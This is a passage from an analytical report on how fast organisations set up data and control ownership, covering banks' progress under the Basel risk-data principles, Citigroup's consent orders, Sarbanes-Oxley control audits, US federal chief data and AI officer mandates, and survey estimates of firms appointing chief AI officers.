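This takes time, and successive officers who each stay less than three years may not have enough of it. A data chief who gains influence may also use it for something other than the accuracy of records. In Gartner's survey, 70% of the data leaders had primary responsibility for their organisation's AI strategy.

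## What happened when regulators gave banks a deadline?

Most firms had no deadline for deciding who was responsible for their data, but the world's largest banks did. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, gave them until January 2016 to become able to add up their risks quickly and accurately. Supervisors have rated roughly the same group of banks several times since, which makes this the best-documented attempt to speed up data ownership. One bank met the deadline, and two of 31 were fully compliant in June 2022, the date of the latest published ratings. Average ratings rose after 2017, but nobody knows how much they would have risen without a deadline.

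### Adding up one borrower

The Basel Committee wrote in *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) that one of the main lessons of the financial crisis that began in 2007 was that banks' computer systems and data were not good enough for managing risk. Many banks could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose across all their departments and subsidiaries. The Committee considered the consequences severe for both the banks and the financial system.

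The bank mentioned earlier lists one company under three different names in its lending, bond and derivatives departments. Suppose the company is a builder, and the bank has set a limit of £150 million on what it could lose if any single company fails. The lending department has lent the builder £80 million, the bond traders hold £50 million of its bonds, and the derivatives desk would lose another £40 million on contracts with it. Each department is well under the limit, but the bank as a whole is £20 million over it. Nobody sees the total until someone compares the lists by hand, and in a crisis the builder may fail before that happens.

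The Committee responded with 14 principles, 11 for banks and three for their supervisors. Bankers call them BCBS 239, after the document's number.

| Principles for banks | What the bank needs | In the builder's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: governance | A board and senior managers who approve the arrangements, pay for them and know where the gaps are | The board knows if its figures leave out a foreign subsidiary |
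| 2: data architecture and IT | Systems that work in a crisis as well as in normal times, with one identifier for each customer | All three departments use the same code for the builder |
| 3 and 4: accuracy, completeness | Correct totals, mostly automatic, that leave out nothing important | The total includes the derivatives as well as the loans |
| 5 and 6: timeliness, adaptability | Up-to-date figures, and answers to questions nobody planned for | Staff can produce the total today, and tomorrow the total for every builder in Spain |
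| 7 to 11: reporting | Accurate, comprehensive and clear reports that reach the right people often enough | The board learns that the bank is over its limit while it can still sell the bonds |

The Committee also wanted clear responsibility for the data. Under the principles, business departments and IT both own risk data, and the business owner has to make sure that staff enter it correctly, keep it current and follow the agreed definitions. Regulation had already led some banks to appoint chief data officers, but these duties fell to the managers whose staff enter the records. In the example, the head of lending would be responsible for how the lending department records the builder.

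The Committee let banks keep several data models if they had reliable automatic checks between them. Banks could also do some of the work by hand if they documented and controlled that work.

The deadline seems to have been chosen to match another rule, not from an estimate of how long the work would take. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, had recommended the beginning of 2016 because the same banks would have to start holding extra capital then. The Committee wanted a deadline because it feared that as memories of the crisis faded, banks would put off the improvements, which cost a lot at once and pay off only over the long term.

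### Always about two years away

In the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (December 2013), 10 of 30 banks reported that they would miss the deadline, mainly because of large IT and data projects that would take several years. Many were struggling with first-stage tasks such as deciding who was responsible for what, and relied on extensive manual workarounds. A year later, the Committee's *Second progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015) found that the number expecting to miss the deadline had risen to 14 of 31.

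Even those forecasts were far too hopeful. For the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the "Principles for effective risk data aggregation"* (2017), supervisors rated the banks instead of relying on the banks' own ratings. Only one bank had fully complied by the deadline, and the Committee called the level of compliance unsatisfactory. According to Digital Finance Analytics' blog post *Basel Committee’s Adverse Assessment of G-SIBs Risk-Reporting Practices Is Credit Negative*, the Committee expected one more bank to have complied by the time the report came out, and another 24 to do so by the end of 2018.

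Supervisors rated three banks fully compliant in their next assessment, which covered 2017. But the Basel Committee (2018) wrote that most banks had made "at best, marginal progress" that year and that many had pushed back the date when they expected to finish. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) reported that no bank was fully compliant at the end of 2018, the deadline for almost all of them, and gave a new set of expected dates. The 2023 report of the same title, which used ratings from June 2022, counted two fully compliant banks.

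| When the forecast was made | Banks expected to comply | By | Banks that complied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Up to 20 of 30 | January 2016 | 1 |
| 2014 | Up to 17 of 31 | January 2016 | 1 |
| Early 2017 | 26 of 30 | End of 2018 | None of 34 |
| 2019 | 23 of 34 | End of 2020 | 2 of 31, in June 2022 |

The group of banks changed a little between reports as regulators added to their list of the most important ones, but not by enough to explain the gap. Banks made the first two forecasts, while supervisors were involved in the later ones, which were no more accurate. From 2013 to 2019, the forecasts always had most banks finishing within about two years.

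### What a rating of 4 means

Supervisors rate a bank on each principle from 1 to 4. A 4 means the bank fully complies using its existing systems and processes. A 3 means only minor work remains, and a 2 means significant work remains. A 1 means the bank has not adopted the principle at all.

A bank is fully compliant only if it gets a 4 on all eleven principles. One lower rating rules it out, just as one wrong field fails a whole record in the check of a hundred records. If each bank had a 78% chance of a 4 on each principle, and the ratings were independent, about two of the 31 banks would get eleven 4s (0.78 to the eleventh power is 6.5%). But a bank with poor governance or poor systems will probably do badly on the other principles too, so two banks could also be fully compliant in a group with far fewer 4s. The number of fully compliant banks is therefore a poor measure of how the rest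 are doing.

The average ratings are more useful. They were higher across the principles as a whole in 2022 than in 2017, and most banks had a 3 or a 4. But almost all of the gain came by 2019. The overall average rose by only 0.03 points between 2019 and 2022, according to PwC calculations cited in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026). With 31 banks rated on 11 principles, that is equivalent to about ten of the 341 ratings going up by one grade and the rest staying the same.

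Average scores for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of risk reports fell in those years, while those for completeness, adaptability and clarity hardly changed. Governance scores also became more spread out. More banks scored a 4 in 2022 than in 2019, but more also scored a 2 and one dropped to a 1, which pulled the average down.

Governance is also the principle closest to data ownership. Supervisors reported that by the end of 2018 banks had made substantial progress on it, partly by giving people clear responsibility for risk data, and had appointed data owners and stewards. Systems were the weak point, with nine banks materially non-compliant on data architecture and IT. Three and a half years later, some banks that had appeared to have the right people in place no longer satisfied their supervisors.

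### Worse data or a closer look?

A bank's rating can fall even if its data hasn't got worse. The Committee thought the three banks lost their full marks partly because banks had become more aware of the problem and analysed it in more depth, and partly because they had widened the scope of their projects. Supervisors were learning too, and some had raised their expectations. By 2022, supervisors in some countries had also started using more intrusive methods, such as on-site inspections.

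Some of the drop was probably real, because the pandemic tested the banks. Supervisors suddenly wanted more frequent reports, with detailed figures that banks did not normally produce. Some banks had to go back to compiling reports by hand, which takes so many people that supervisors doubted the banks could keep it up through a long crisis. A manual process may look adequate in a quiet year, when the same report goes out once a month. So it makes sense that timeliness was one of the principles that slipped.

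The 2013 principles allow supervisors to test whether a bank can produce figures on a chosen risk at short notice. Some supervisors run these tests, which they call fire drills. A drill shows what staff can do, which an organisation chart naming data owners does not. In 2023 the Committee was still recommending that supervisors use drills and inspections more.

### Money, boards and old systems

The Committee gave much the same reasons for the delays in report after report. Banks' programmes were often underfunded and too narrow, and boards and senior managers did not pay them enough attention. Several banks also failed to work out how their projects depended on one another. The bank in the example can't give the builder a single code until the lending, bond and derivatives systems can all store it, so a delay in replacing any of them delays the total.

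Some of these causes take longer to remove than others. A board can increase a budget at its next meeting, but replacing an old system in dozens of countries takes years, even with ample funding. The Committee wrote that strong governance alone cannot overcome old or fragmented systems.

The Committee did describe banks where governance helped. At one unnamed bank, a network of data owners is responsible for data from the point of entry to the final report. Anyone who is unsure what a figure means asks its owner, who must also fix any quality problems. The chief executive chaired the committee that checked on the project every month. The Committee reports that data management and monitoring improved, but it gives no error counts, and supervisors chose the cases as illustrations.

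Some other banks considered themselves fully compliant, in a few cases for several years, while they were still running long programmes to fix data problems throughout the bank. Most of them took the principles to cover a narrower set of data than the one that was causing trouble. This is the second kind of decoupling that Bromley and Powell described, in which people do the prescribed work and the problem remains. Before the deadline, Markets Media's *G-SIBs face 2016 risk deadline* quoted a warning that banks would do things "with a very thin veneer" and not change inside. It also quoted the more hopeful view that the largest banks were treating the principles as a chance to change how they worked.

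The deadline also had little force behind it. The Committee can't make law, and some countries never made the principles binding on their banks, although all of them supported them. When supervisors found faults, they mostly sent letters or made the bank pay for an independent review. They hardly ever used their powers to make the bank hold more capital, or to stop it from expanding or paying out money to shareholders. A bank's managers could reasonably conclude that missing the deadline would be embarrassing but would cost the bank little.

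### Still on the agenda in 2026

The Basel Committee has not published new ratings since 2023. Its newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (January 2026) draws on meetings with banks and supervisors and does not give the number of compliant banks. The Committee credits the principles with bringing data governance to the attention of boards, but says that resistance to change, split responsibilities and a lack of interest from senior managers were still holding up the work at some banks. The use of AI to combine risk data was at an early stage, and the Committee noted that it would depend on good data.

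The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has taken a harder line. In its priorities for 2025 to 2027, the ECB (2024) said that some banks had still not dealt with major shortcomings in their risk data, despite years of contact with supervisors. In May 2024 it had issued a guide to what it expected, and it threatened to escalate if banks did not do more. The consultancy EY, which Kutler quotes, thought the guide was necessary because banks interpreted the principles differently and many had taken shortcuts.

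The ECB kept risk data on the list in its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025). According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB's plans included further reviews of whether banks were fixing earlier findings, and on-site inspections where the findings had been severe. Starling Insights reports that ECB officials also cited slow progress on risk data. The ECB published its next priorities, *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), on 19 November 2026.

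A day later, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters had poor scores. The findings concern cyber security and IT in general, not risk data. But old IT is one of the main reasons banks' risk data remain poor, and the findings suggest that banks still have a lot of it to fix.

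### Citigroup's consent orders

Regulators did take enforcement action against Citigroup, one of the banks covered by the January 2016 deadline. Since 2020 it has been under consent orders from two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Consent orders are formal agreements to fix problems under a regulator's supervision.

- **2020.** Citi mistakenly sent about $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon, as Invezz recalls in *Citigroup gets regulatory relief as Fed lifts trading risk notices* (2025). In October the two regulators issued their orders. They had found that Citi's risk management, internal controls and data governance were not suitable for a bank of its size and complexity, according to Fortune's *Citigroup CFO tells Goldman Sachs audience why his bank failed to meet* (2024). Citi also had to pay a fine of $400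 million.
- **2023.** The Federal Reserve examined the bank and found that it still had deficiencies in its data and had not made enough progress, according to Banking Exchange's *Citibank fined $136 million over unresolved data issues*.
- **July 2024.** The regulators fined Citi another $136 million for moving too slowly. The Federal Reserve's share was $60.6 million and the OCC's $75 million, according to American Banker's *How much damage will Citi incur from its 'bad report card'?*. The OCC also amended its order to add new requirements.
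- **Late 2024.** The Federal Reserve sent Citi three notices about how it measured the risk that its partners in derivatives trades would default. In December the bank's own internal auditors found some of the work on risk management inadequate, as Reuters reported in an article that The Wealth Advisor reprinted.
- **December 2025.** The OCC withdrew its 2024 amendment but kept the 2020 order, according to American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*. The Federal Reserve lifted notices about trading risk in the same month.
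- **January 2026.** An analyst pressed chief executive Jane Fraser to suggest that Citi would shed the penalties that year. She replied, "I wouldn't go quite as far as you," according to Bloomberg's *Citi Slumps as CEO Tempers Expectations on Regulatory Penalties* (2026).
- **October 2026.** Citi planned to give regulators an internal audit of its work by the first quarter of 2027, if not earlier, in the hope that they would lift the orders. This comes from PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026), which cites Reuters and its unnamed sources.

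If Citi keeps to that plan, it will have taken about six and a half years to be ready to ask regulators to end the orders, and they would still have to agree. Earlier in 2026, some Citi executives told clients they expected to finish the work that year, according to Tiger Brokers' *Citigroup aims to complete work on consent orders this year, sources say* (2026). In mid-October, the bank was still trying to get out of the orders, according to Almazora's *Citi sees Q3 profit jump as wealth unit books record $38B* (2026).

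The Revlon payment is the best-known part of the story but a poor guide to the rest, because sending money to the wrong people is a failure of payment controls, whereas the Basel principles are about adding up risks. Citi's data problems also began before the payment. In its statement on the day of the orders, Citi (2020) said it already had large repair projects under way and that each would take several years.

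Data was among the slowest parts to fix. When the regulators fined Citi in 2024, they acknowledged meaningful progress but saw persistent weaknesses "in particular with regard to data". Fraser admitted in a statement that the bank had not moved quickly enough on data quality and promised to spend whatever was necessary. At the end of 2025, after the partial relief, the finance chief still expected to work on data quality next.

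So money was probably not the main constraint by then, but attention may have been. Citi was reorganising the whole company and planned to cut 20,000 jobs by 2026, while still hiring people for risk and control work. Banking Dive reported that unnamed sources had told Reuters the overhaul may have slowed the repairs. This is plausible, since it is hard to keep data owners in place while their departments are merging, but the sources could not show how fast the work would have gone without the overhaul.

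The relief in December 2025 is only modest evidence that the data improved. In October a senior Federal Reserve official had told examiners to close notices promptly once a bank's internal auditors confirmed a fix, provided the examiners were satisfied with the audit. Some of the relief may therefore reflect lighter supervision. But Citi's auditors had rejected some of the bank's work a year earlier, so they do not seem to approve everything.

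### Did the deadline fail?

The deadline failed as a forecast of when banks would finish the work. Only one bank met it, and later dates that banks and supervisors set with far more knowledge of the work also proved wrong. A deadline that nearly everyone misses can also lose its force, because a bank that is late alongside 28 others has less to fear than one that is late alone.

The deadline may still have pushed banks to act. Banks appointed data owners and stewards, wrote data dictionaries, and raised their ratings on every principle between the 2017 and 2019 assessments. Boards now have to deal with data governance. The Committee had feared that banks would lose interest as the crisis receded, but supervisors and banks are still working on the problem more than ten years later.

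Banks might have done some of this without being told to. Firms in other industries were also appointing chief data officers then, and banks had commercial reasons to want better data. BT and Ciba offer a rough comparison. Neither had a regulator's deadline for its master data, and their records still had serious faults after six and twelve years. The banks had more complicated systems than either company, so it is unclear whether being mostly at 3 or 4 after nine years is slow or fast.

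A better test would compare countries that made the principles binding with those that did not. If the deadline mattered, ratings should have risen faster in the first group. Outsiders can't check this because the Committee's reports contain only anonymous results.

From the evidence, I think the deadline led banks to name people responsible for data quality sooner, but did much less to speed up the replacement of old systems.

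A bank can appoint a data owner within weeks, and supervisors saw the largest early gains in that area. The later decline in governance ratings suggests that some of those appointments did not last or had little effect from the start.

In 2023 the Committee thought tougher enforcement would help, and it urged supervisors to consider capital requirements, limits on business and fines for banks that had been deficient for a long time. Citi had paid $400 million by then and was still behind. But regulators fined Citi because its problems were serious, and it might have been further behind without the fine, so we can't tell from one bank whether tougher enforcement would have helped.

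A deadline can also encourage work that has to be redone. In 2013 many banks relied on manual workarounds to compile their risk figures. By 2019, some had given up on quick fixes and were planning comprehensive repairs to their data. The Committee listed this among the changes at banks that expected to comply only after 2020.

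## Has a company-wide control ever been set up quickly, and what did haste cost?

Large US companies set up a demanding new control in about two and a half years under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. It also made companies test the controls behind the accounts every year and have an outside auditor check them. The Basel Committee's deadline for banks had much less force behind it. But the companies had existing work to build on, the first year cost far more than expected, and the audit regulator replaced its standard after three years.

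### What the Act required

Congress passed the Act after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. It dealt with controls, the routines that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. At the furniture firm, for example, a second person might have to approve any payment to a new supplier, and a clerk might compare the bank statement with the ledger every month. If the firm's shares traded in New York, section 404 of the Act would require its managers to assess these controls every year and publish the result. An auditor would then test the controls and give an opinion. The managers could not call the controls effective if there was a material weakness, a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the published accounts.

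The Act did not require companies to change any controls. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, points out that a 1977 law already required adequate controls. A company may still report a material weakness and leave it unfixed. Section 404 relied on investors and the risk of lawsuits to discourage this. Coates (2025) also told Congress that control systems existed long before the Act.

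Many companies had neglected the 1977 law, though. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that the Act created, wrote in its *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) that many companies had to document their controls for the first time in 2004, and that some found numerous faults to repair. So part of the work done in the rush was overdue.

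### The first year

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted rules for companies in May 2003 but did not approve the PCAOB's standard for the new audits until June 2004. A large company whose financial year ended in December then had about six months before the date on which its auditor would judge its controls.

Companies finished their own assessments late, so auditors often had to plan their work before the companies had a settled set of controls. Few people had experience testing controls. The standard encouraged auditors to use the same tests for the accounts and the controls, but in most of the audits that the PCAOB inspected, they ran two separate audits side by side. They may have feared that a control would fail late in the year and force them to redo their work on the accounts. Running two audits protected them against that but took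 more work.

Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. They reported spending an average of $4.36 million to comply with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 39% more than the 2004 estimates, according to Accounting Today. The SEC had estimated $91,000 per company, which critics later told Congress was too low by a factor of 48.

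That comparison is unfair. Coates and Srinivasan explain that the SEC's figure covered only a company's own assessment, and that the SEC had said it could not estimate the auditor's fee. Internal costs in the survey averaged $1.34 million, about fifteen times the SEC's figure, but the companies surveyed were much larger than the typical listed company. The SEC probably underestimated the cost badly, though the survey can't show by how much.

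### Why the audit standard lasted three years

The PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors often tested everything about equally thoroughly, so they did too much work in low-risk areas and sometimes too little in high-risk ones. At the furniture firm, auditors might have spent as long on the petty cash as on the sales figures, where a false entry would do far more damage. The PCAOB wanted them to begin with the accounts as a whole, decide where a serious error was most likely, and then choose which controls to test.

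Guidance was slow to change this. The PCAOB's staff published four sets of questions and answers between June 2004 and January 2005, and the board issued a policy statement in May 2005. By one estimate in Treasury & Risk (2007), perhaps 10% of the large companies covered by the Act pushed for risk-based testing before the rules changed. In many cases their auditors refused. Auditors who test everything are harder to blame later, and the first standard gave them little reason to risk testing less.

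The new standard, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), acknowledged that costs had been higher than expected and that some of the effort had seemed unnecessary. It let auditors test fewer low-level controls where a higher-level control was precise enough, and adapt the audit to smaller companies. According to the Federal Register (2007), it also let them consider what they had learned in earlier audits, and no longer required them to evaluate the managers' assessment process.

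Costs fell afterwards. In a staff survey, the SEC (2009) found that companies subject to the audit spent an average of $2.87 million in the year before the changes and $2.33 million in the year after, and expected to spend $2.03 million the year after that. SEC staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and others who rely on company accounts, and most thought the benefits had not changed much over time. If auditors could drop that much work without these people noticing a loss, some of it had probably been wasted.

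But the new standard explains only part of the improvement. Before it arrived, inspectors had found that audits were becoming more efficient as auditors gained experience and no longer faced the first year's time pressure (Journal of Accountancy, 2007).

### Did the accounts become more reliable?

In 2005, auditors judged the controls ineffective at 16.9% of the companies covered by section 404. By 2010, the share was 2.4%. Some of the drop came from real repairs. In the PCAOB's 2007 *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, a board member said that companies had corrected thousands of previously undetected faults. Some of the drop may also have come from less thorough testing after 2007, or from companies not reporting faults.

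*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that, among companies that had to correct published accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had admitted to the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. That share fell over time. Similarly, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, cited a study in which only 34% of companies that later corrected their accounts had received a warning from their auditor about controls during the period of the error or the year before.

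Both studies include only companies whose controls had already let an error through. They leave out any company that admitted a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error, so they probably make the system look worse than it is. Still, most of the companies they studied had not warned investors.

Companies may have had a reason to stay silent about weaknesses in their controls. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth* that companies that had admitted weaknesses were, if anything, more likely to face penalties after correcting their accounts. An executive who has reported a weakness can't easily claim later not to have known about it.

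Cunningham (2025), a critic of the Act, told Congress that a company's accounts can be correct despite weak controls, or wrong despite strong ones. That is true of individual companies, but controls could still help on average. To find out, researchers need to compare similar companies that did not have to test their controls, and few large ones were available because the Act covered nearly all of them at once.

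The SEC postponed section 404 for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. Companies just above that line were much like those just below it, so Peter Iliev compared the two groups to see what section 404 changed, in a study that Coates and Srinivasan describe. The companies that had to comply reported lower accruals, which are amounts recorded before any cash moves, such as income from unpaid invoices. Managers can inflate profits by being optimistic about accruals, so Iliev took the difference as a sign of more cautious accounts.

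The audit raised these companies' audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million. Share prices of smaller companies rose when the SEC postponed their deadline, which suggests that investors thought the costs to those companies outweighed the benefits. These results may not apply to large companies.

The evidence is weaker for large companies. Studies find that managers used accruals to flatter profits increasingly until 2002 and less after that. But some switched to other methods, such as changing production or discretionary spending to meet a profit target. Stock exchanges also changed their rules at about the same time, and the scandals probably made everyone more careful. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that accounts seem to have improved but that research has not established how much of this was due to the Act.

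In the SEC's survey, 73% of executives said section 404 had improved their companies' controls and 49% said it had improved their financial reporting. But only 19% thought the benefits outweighed the costs for years completed after the 2007 changes, and 20% thought they were about equal. Much of the benefit goes to investors, so executives may well undervalue it.

### Appointing officers by order

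The US government has twice ordered its agencies to create a data or AI post by a set date. The Evidence Act, signed in January 2019, gave the 24 largest agencies until 13 July to appoint a chief data officer. Twelve had named one by then, according to MeriTalk. In March 2024 a memorandum from the White House budget office gave agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer (CAIO), the executive in charge of an organisation's use of AI. All 24 had one by the deadline, the budget office told Axios (2024).

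The AI posts were probably easier to fill because agencies could give the title to an existing executive, such as the chief information officer. Agencies had also known since an executive order the previous October that the posts were coming. In January 2025 Stanford HAI (2025) published a review of the appointments. It found an "overwhelming reliance" on people who held another post at the same time, FedScoop reported, and concluded that the fast deadlines had overshadowed the role's wider purpose.

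The work behind the posts took longer than creating them. In December 2020 GAO reviewed four federal bodies, including the Department of Agriculture, and found that all had chief data officers and a framework for data governance. But they still had to assess how well developed their data systems were and how well their staff understood data. GAO also found that the White House budget office had not issued guidance on data inventories due in July 2019 or a report on agencies' performance due in January 2020. By October 2022, 82 chief data officers sat on the government's council for them, according to GAO.

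The AI officers' practical test was to be a deadline of 1 December 2024, by which agencies had to put safeguards on AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or in most cases stop using it, according to ITPro's *The White House wants US government agencies to hire a chief artificial*. Seven weeks after that date, a new president cancelled the order behind the policy, and GAO notes that new memoranda followed. *Checking In on the CAIOs* (Rea, 2026), a blog post by an events company, reported in April 2026 that all major agencies still had an AI officer.

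Agencies' use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Lyskawa's *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (2026) reports that they were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they bought. An agency can appoint an officer in 60 days, but it will repeat its mistakes if it doesn't record them.

### Twice the effort in half the time

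In 1989 the business researchers Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool named the problem of building a capability in a hurry "time compression diseconomies." They claimed that spending on research at a steady rate adds more to a company's knowledge than spending at twice the rate for half as long. They compared this to a business degree, since students may not learn as much in one year as in two even if everything except the time is doubled.

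Suppose that a team's monthly progress grows with the square root of its size, because extra people get in each other's way and wait for the same managers. Then:

progress = months × √(number of people)

Assume, for illustration, that a team's monthly progress grows with the square root of its size. Ten people working for 24 months then make 24 × √10 ≈ 76 units of progress. Twenty people working for 12 months make 12 × √20 ≈ 54 units, or 71% as much for the same labour. Matching the first team in a year would take 40 people and twice the labour. Some tasks, such as typing in old records, can be split among more people with almost no loss.

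In 2002, Freek Vermeulen and Harry Barkema studied 22 Dutch companies that expanded abroad between 1967 and 1992. Companies gained less profit from their foreign subsidiaries when they added them quickly or in irregular bursts. This is only indirect evidence about the cost of setting up controls quickly, because running subsidiaries is quite different from testing controls, and a company that expands in a rush may also choose worse subsidiaries.

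Sarbanes-Oxley allows a closer comparison because companies became subject to the audit in different years. The first four figures are averages from a Kinney and Shepardson study that the SEC cites, and the last is a median that GAO calculated from 98 companies.

| First year of the controls audit | Rise in audit fees that year |
| --- | --- |
| 2004 | 114% |
| 2005 | 100% |
| 2006 | 91% |
| 2007, when the new standard took effect | 54% |
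| Between 2019 and 2023 | 13% |

Every company in the table was new to the audit, but the later ones had auditors who had already gained experience with other clients. Under the same standard, a company that paid $1 million for its audit the year before would have paid $2.14 million if it started in 2004 and $1.91 million if it started in 2006, a saving of about 11%. The new standard and another year of experience cut the bill by a further 19%.

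Different kinds of companies started complying each year, which weakens the comparison. Most large companies started in 2004, while later ones had usually just grown past a threshold. The companies GAO studied also had more time to prepare, and some paid their auditor to examine their controls in advance. Their fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before.

The companies' own work may have been harder to shorten. In the SEC's survey, companies in their second year of the audit spent significantly less after the 2007 changes, but the drop in total costs for companies in their first year was not statistically significant. Auditors could use what they had learned from earlier clients, but each new company still had to find out how its own controls worked.

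A company can gain some of that knowledge only at certain times of year. It closes its annual accounts once a year, and the problems of doing so, such as late invoices and staff on holiday, show up only then. Adding staff doesn't let it learn about them sooner. The furniture firm would likewise need to go through a Christmas to learn whether its refund agent applies the longer returns period. Rehearsals help with problems that somebody thought to rehearse, but a real failure can reveal one that nobody had imagined.

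An auditor with 30 clients, though, can see 30 closes in one season, which is probably one reason the auditors' part of the work got cheaper so quickly.

### What haste broke

The damage took several forms, some of them easier to document than others:

- **Paperwork took the place of control.** A walkthrough is meant to follow one transaction, such as a furniture order, from the sale to the accounts. Some auditors used a different transaction to test each control, so they never saw how the steps fitted together. The PCAOB later wrote that some walkthroughs met the requirement without achieving its purpose, and it removed other detailed steps that might encourage a "checklist approach". *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* studied 56 companies whose first reviews missed material weaknesses and had to be amended.
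- **Companies paid for work that they did not need.** Separate audits and uniform testing both raised the bill, and the fall in costs after 2007 suggests that companies could have avoided part of it. Some spending would have been necessary anyway, to repair controls that the 1977 law already required.
- **Agencies created posts without settling what they were for.** In a survey of federal chief data officers that MediaPost reported, 75% said they complied with the core parts of the Evidence Act. But half had struggled to define their role, only 54% knew what was expected of them, and 60% named money as a significant barrier. The survey did not measure their authority directly, but an officer with an unclear role and a small budget is unlikely to have much.
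- **Staff left other work undone.** Accountants at smaller companies spent as much as 90% of their time on compliance, according to GAO findings that Fox News reported. That was the extreme, not the average. Company directors also told researchers that the focus on compliance came at the expense of managing risk properly.

### What the faster cases had

Sarbanes-Oxley covered only controls over financial reporting, and a company could decide which controls mattered by working back from the figures it published. The banks' principles covered every important risk in every subsidiary. The narrow scope of Sarbanes-Oxley also left a lot out. The investment bank Bear Stearns received a clean report from its auditor on 28 January 2008 and failed on 14 March, and correct accounts would not necessarily have saved it. The federal orders were narrower still, since an agency could meet the first deadline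 by naming somebody.

Personal liability gave chief executives and finance chiefs a reason to fund and staff the work. Since they had to certify that they had evaluated their company's controls, they could not leave the matter to IT. Nobody can separate the effect of certification from that of the scandals, which had already frightened boards. The federal officers and most of the bankers responsible for risk data faced no similar liability, although regulators fined Citigroup itself.

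The outside auditor made it harder to adopt the controls only for show, because managers had to produce evidence every year for someone who would test it. An auditor who misses most of the warnings is a limited safeguard, but the SEC concluded in a 2011 study that accounts were more reliable when an auditor was involved, according to Compliance Week. The SEC has since proposed to exempt about 60% of the companies that now need the audit. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms and so has an interest in keeping the work, objects.

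Finally, companies could draw on an existing profession. Accountants and auditors already had training, qualifications and shared definitions of an error, and audit firms could spread a new method to thousands of clients. Data stewards had none of this in the 1990s, and their professional association published its first handbook only in 2009. Even so, there were too few accountants in 2004. About seventeen years later, a lack of trained accounting staff was still a factor in 48.7% of the cases where auditors found controls ineffective, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*.

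## How fast are firms putting people in charge of AI agents?

Most firms have no legal duty to put a named person in charge of each AI agent, and no outside auditor checks whether they have. The evidence for late 2026 therefore comes mostly from surveys, many run by companies that sell to the firms they question. The surveys show that firms are creating AI roles, but their estimates of how quickly vary widely. Firms also seem to have adopted AI faster than they have worked out which agents they run, who is responsible for each one and how to stop it. There is almost no evidence on whether oversight has reduced mistakes.

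### Two years or nineteen?

The yearly survey that NewVantage began in 2012, now called the AI & Data Leadership Executive Benchmark Survey, also covers chief AI officers. According to The National Law Review, 38.5% of the nearly 110 firms had one in the 2026 edition, up from 33.1% a year earlier. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent senior leaders and reported a rise from 26% to 76% in a year. The adoption-time formula, which turns two shares into the years a post needs to go from 10% to 90% of firms, gives very different answers:

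| Survey | A year earlier | 2026 | Rise in log-odds (k) | Adoption time (4.39/k) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark survey | 33.1% | 38.5% | 0.235 | about 19 years |
| IBM | 26% | 76% | 2.20 | about 2 years |

The rise IBM reports is hard to believe. For the share of firms with a chief AI officer to go from 26% to 76%, two-thirds of the firms without one would have had to appoint one within about a year. In the benchmark survey, about one in twelve did.

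The 26% probably comes from a different study, IBM's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*. For that study, IBM and its partners contacted more than 2,300 organisations in early 2025, looking for chief AI officers to survey, and found that 26% had one. IBM doesn't say that its 2026 comparison uses this figure, but the numbers match. If it does, part of the 50-point rise comes from asking different people in different firms. The 2025 study put the share at 11% in 2023, and a rise to 26% in two years implies an adoption time of about 8 years.

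IBM also seems to define the post loosely. IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* lists Nike among the companies that have one, although Nike's executive has the title Global Head of Data and AI. At the software company SAP, one person is both chief AI officer and chief technology officer. IBM itself has no chief AI officer, but several employees said Joanne Wright, who runs transformation and operations, was the equivalent. When IBM's writer asked her whether she was in effect the chief AI officer, she answered "Yes and no." The chief executive of any of these companies could reasonably have told a survey that the firm had a chief AI officer.

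Few companies have a senior executive with the exact title of chief AI officer. The Official Board, a commercial database of organisation charts, looked at 45,000 companies with revenue above $100 million. In October 2025 it found 286 chief AI officers among the executives who report to the chief executive or sit one level below, equal to about 0.6% of the companies, according to its *AI takes the lead*. Most of these companies are much smaller than the firms in the benchmark survey, and the count leaves out anyone with a combined title.

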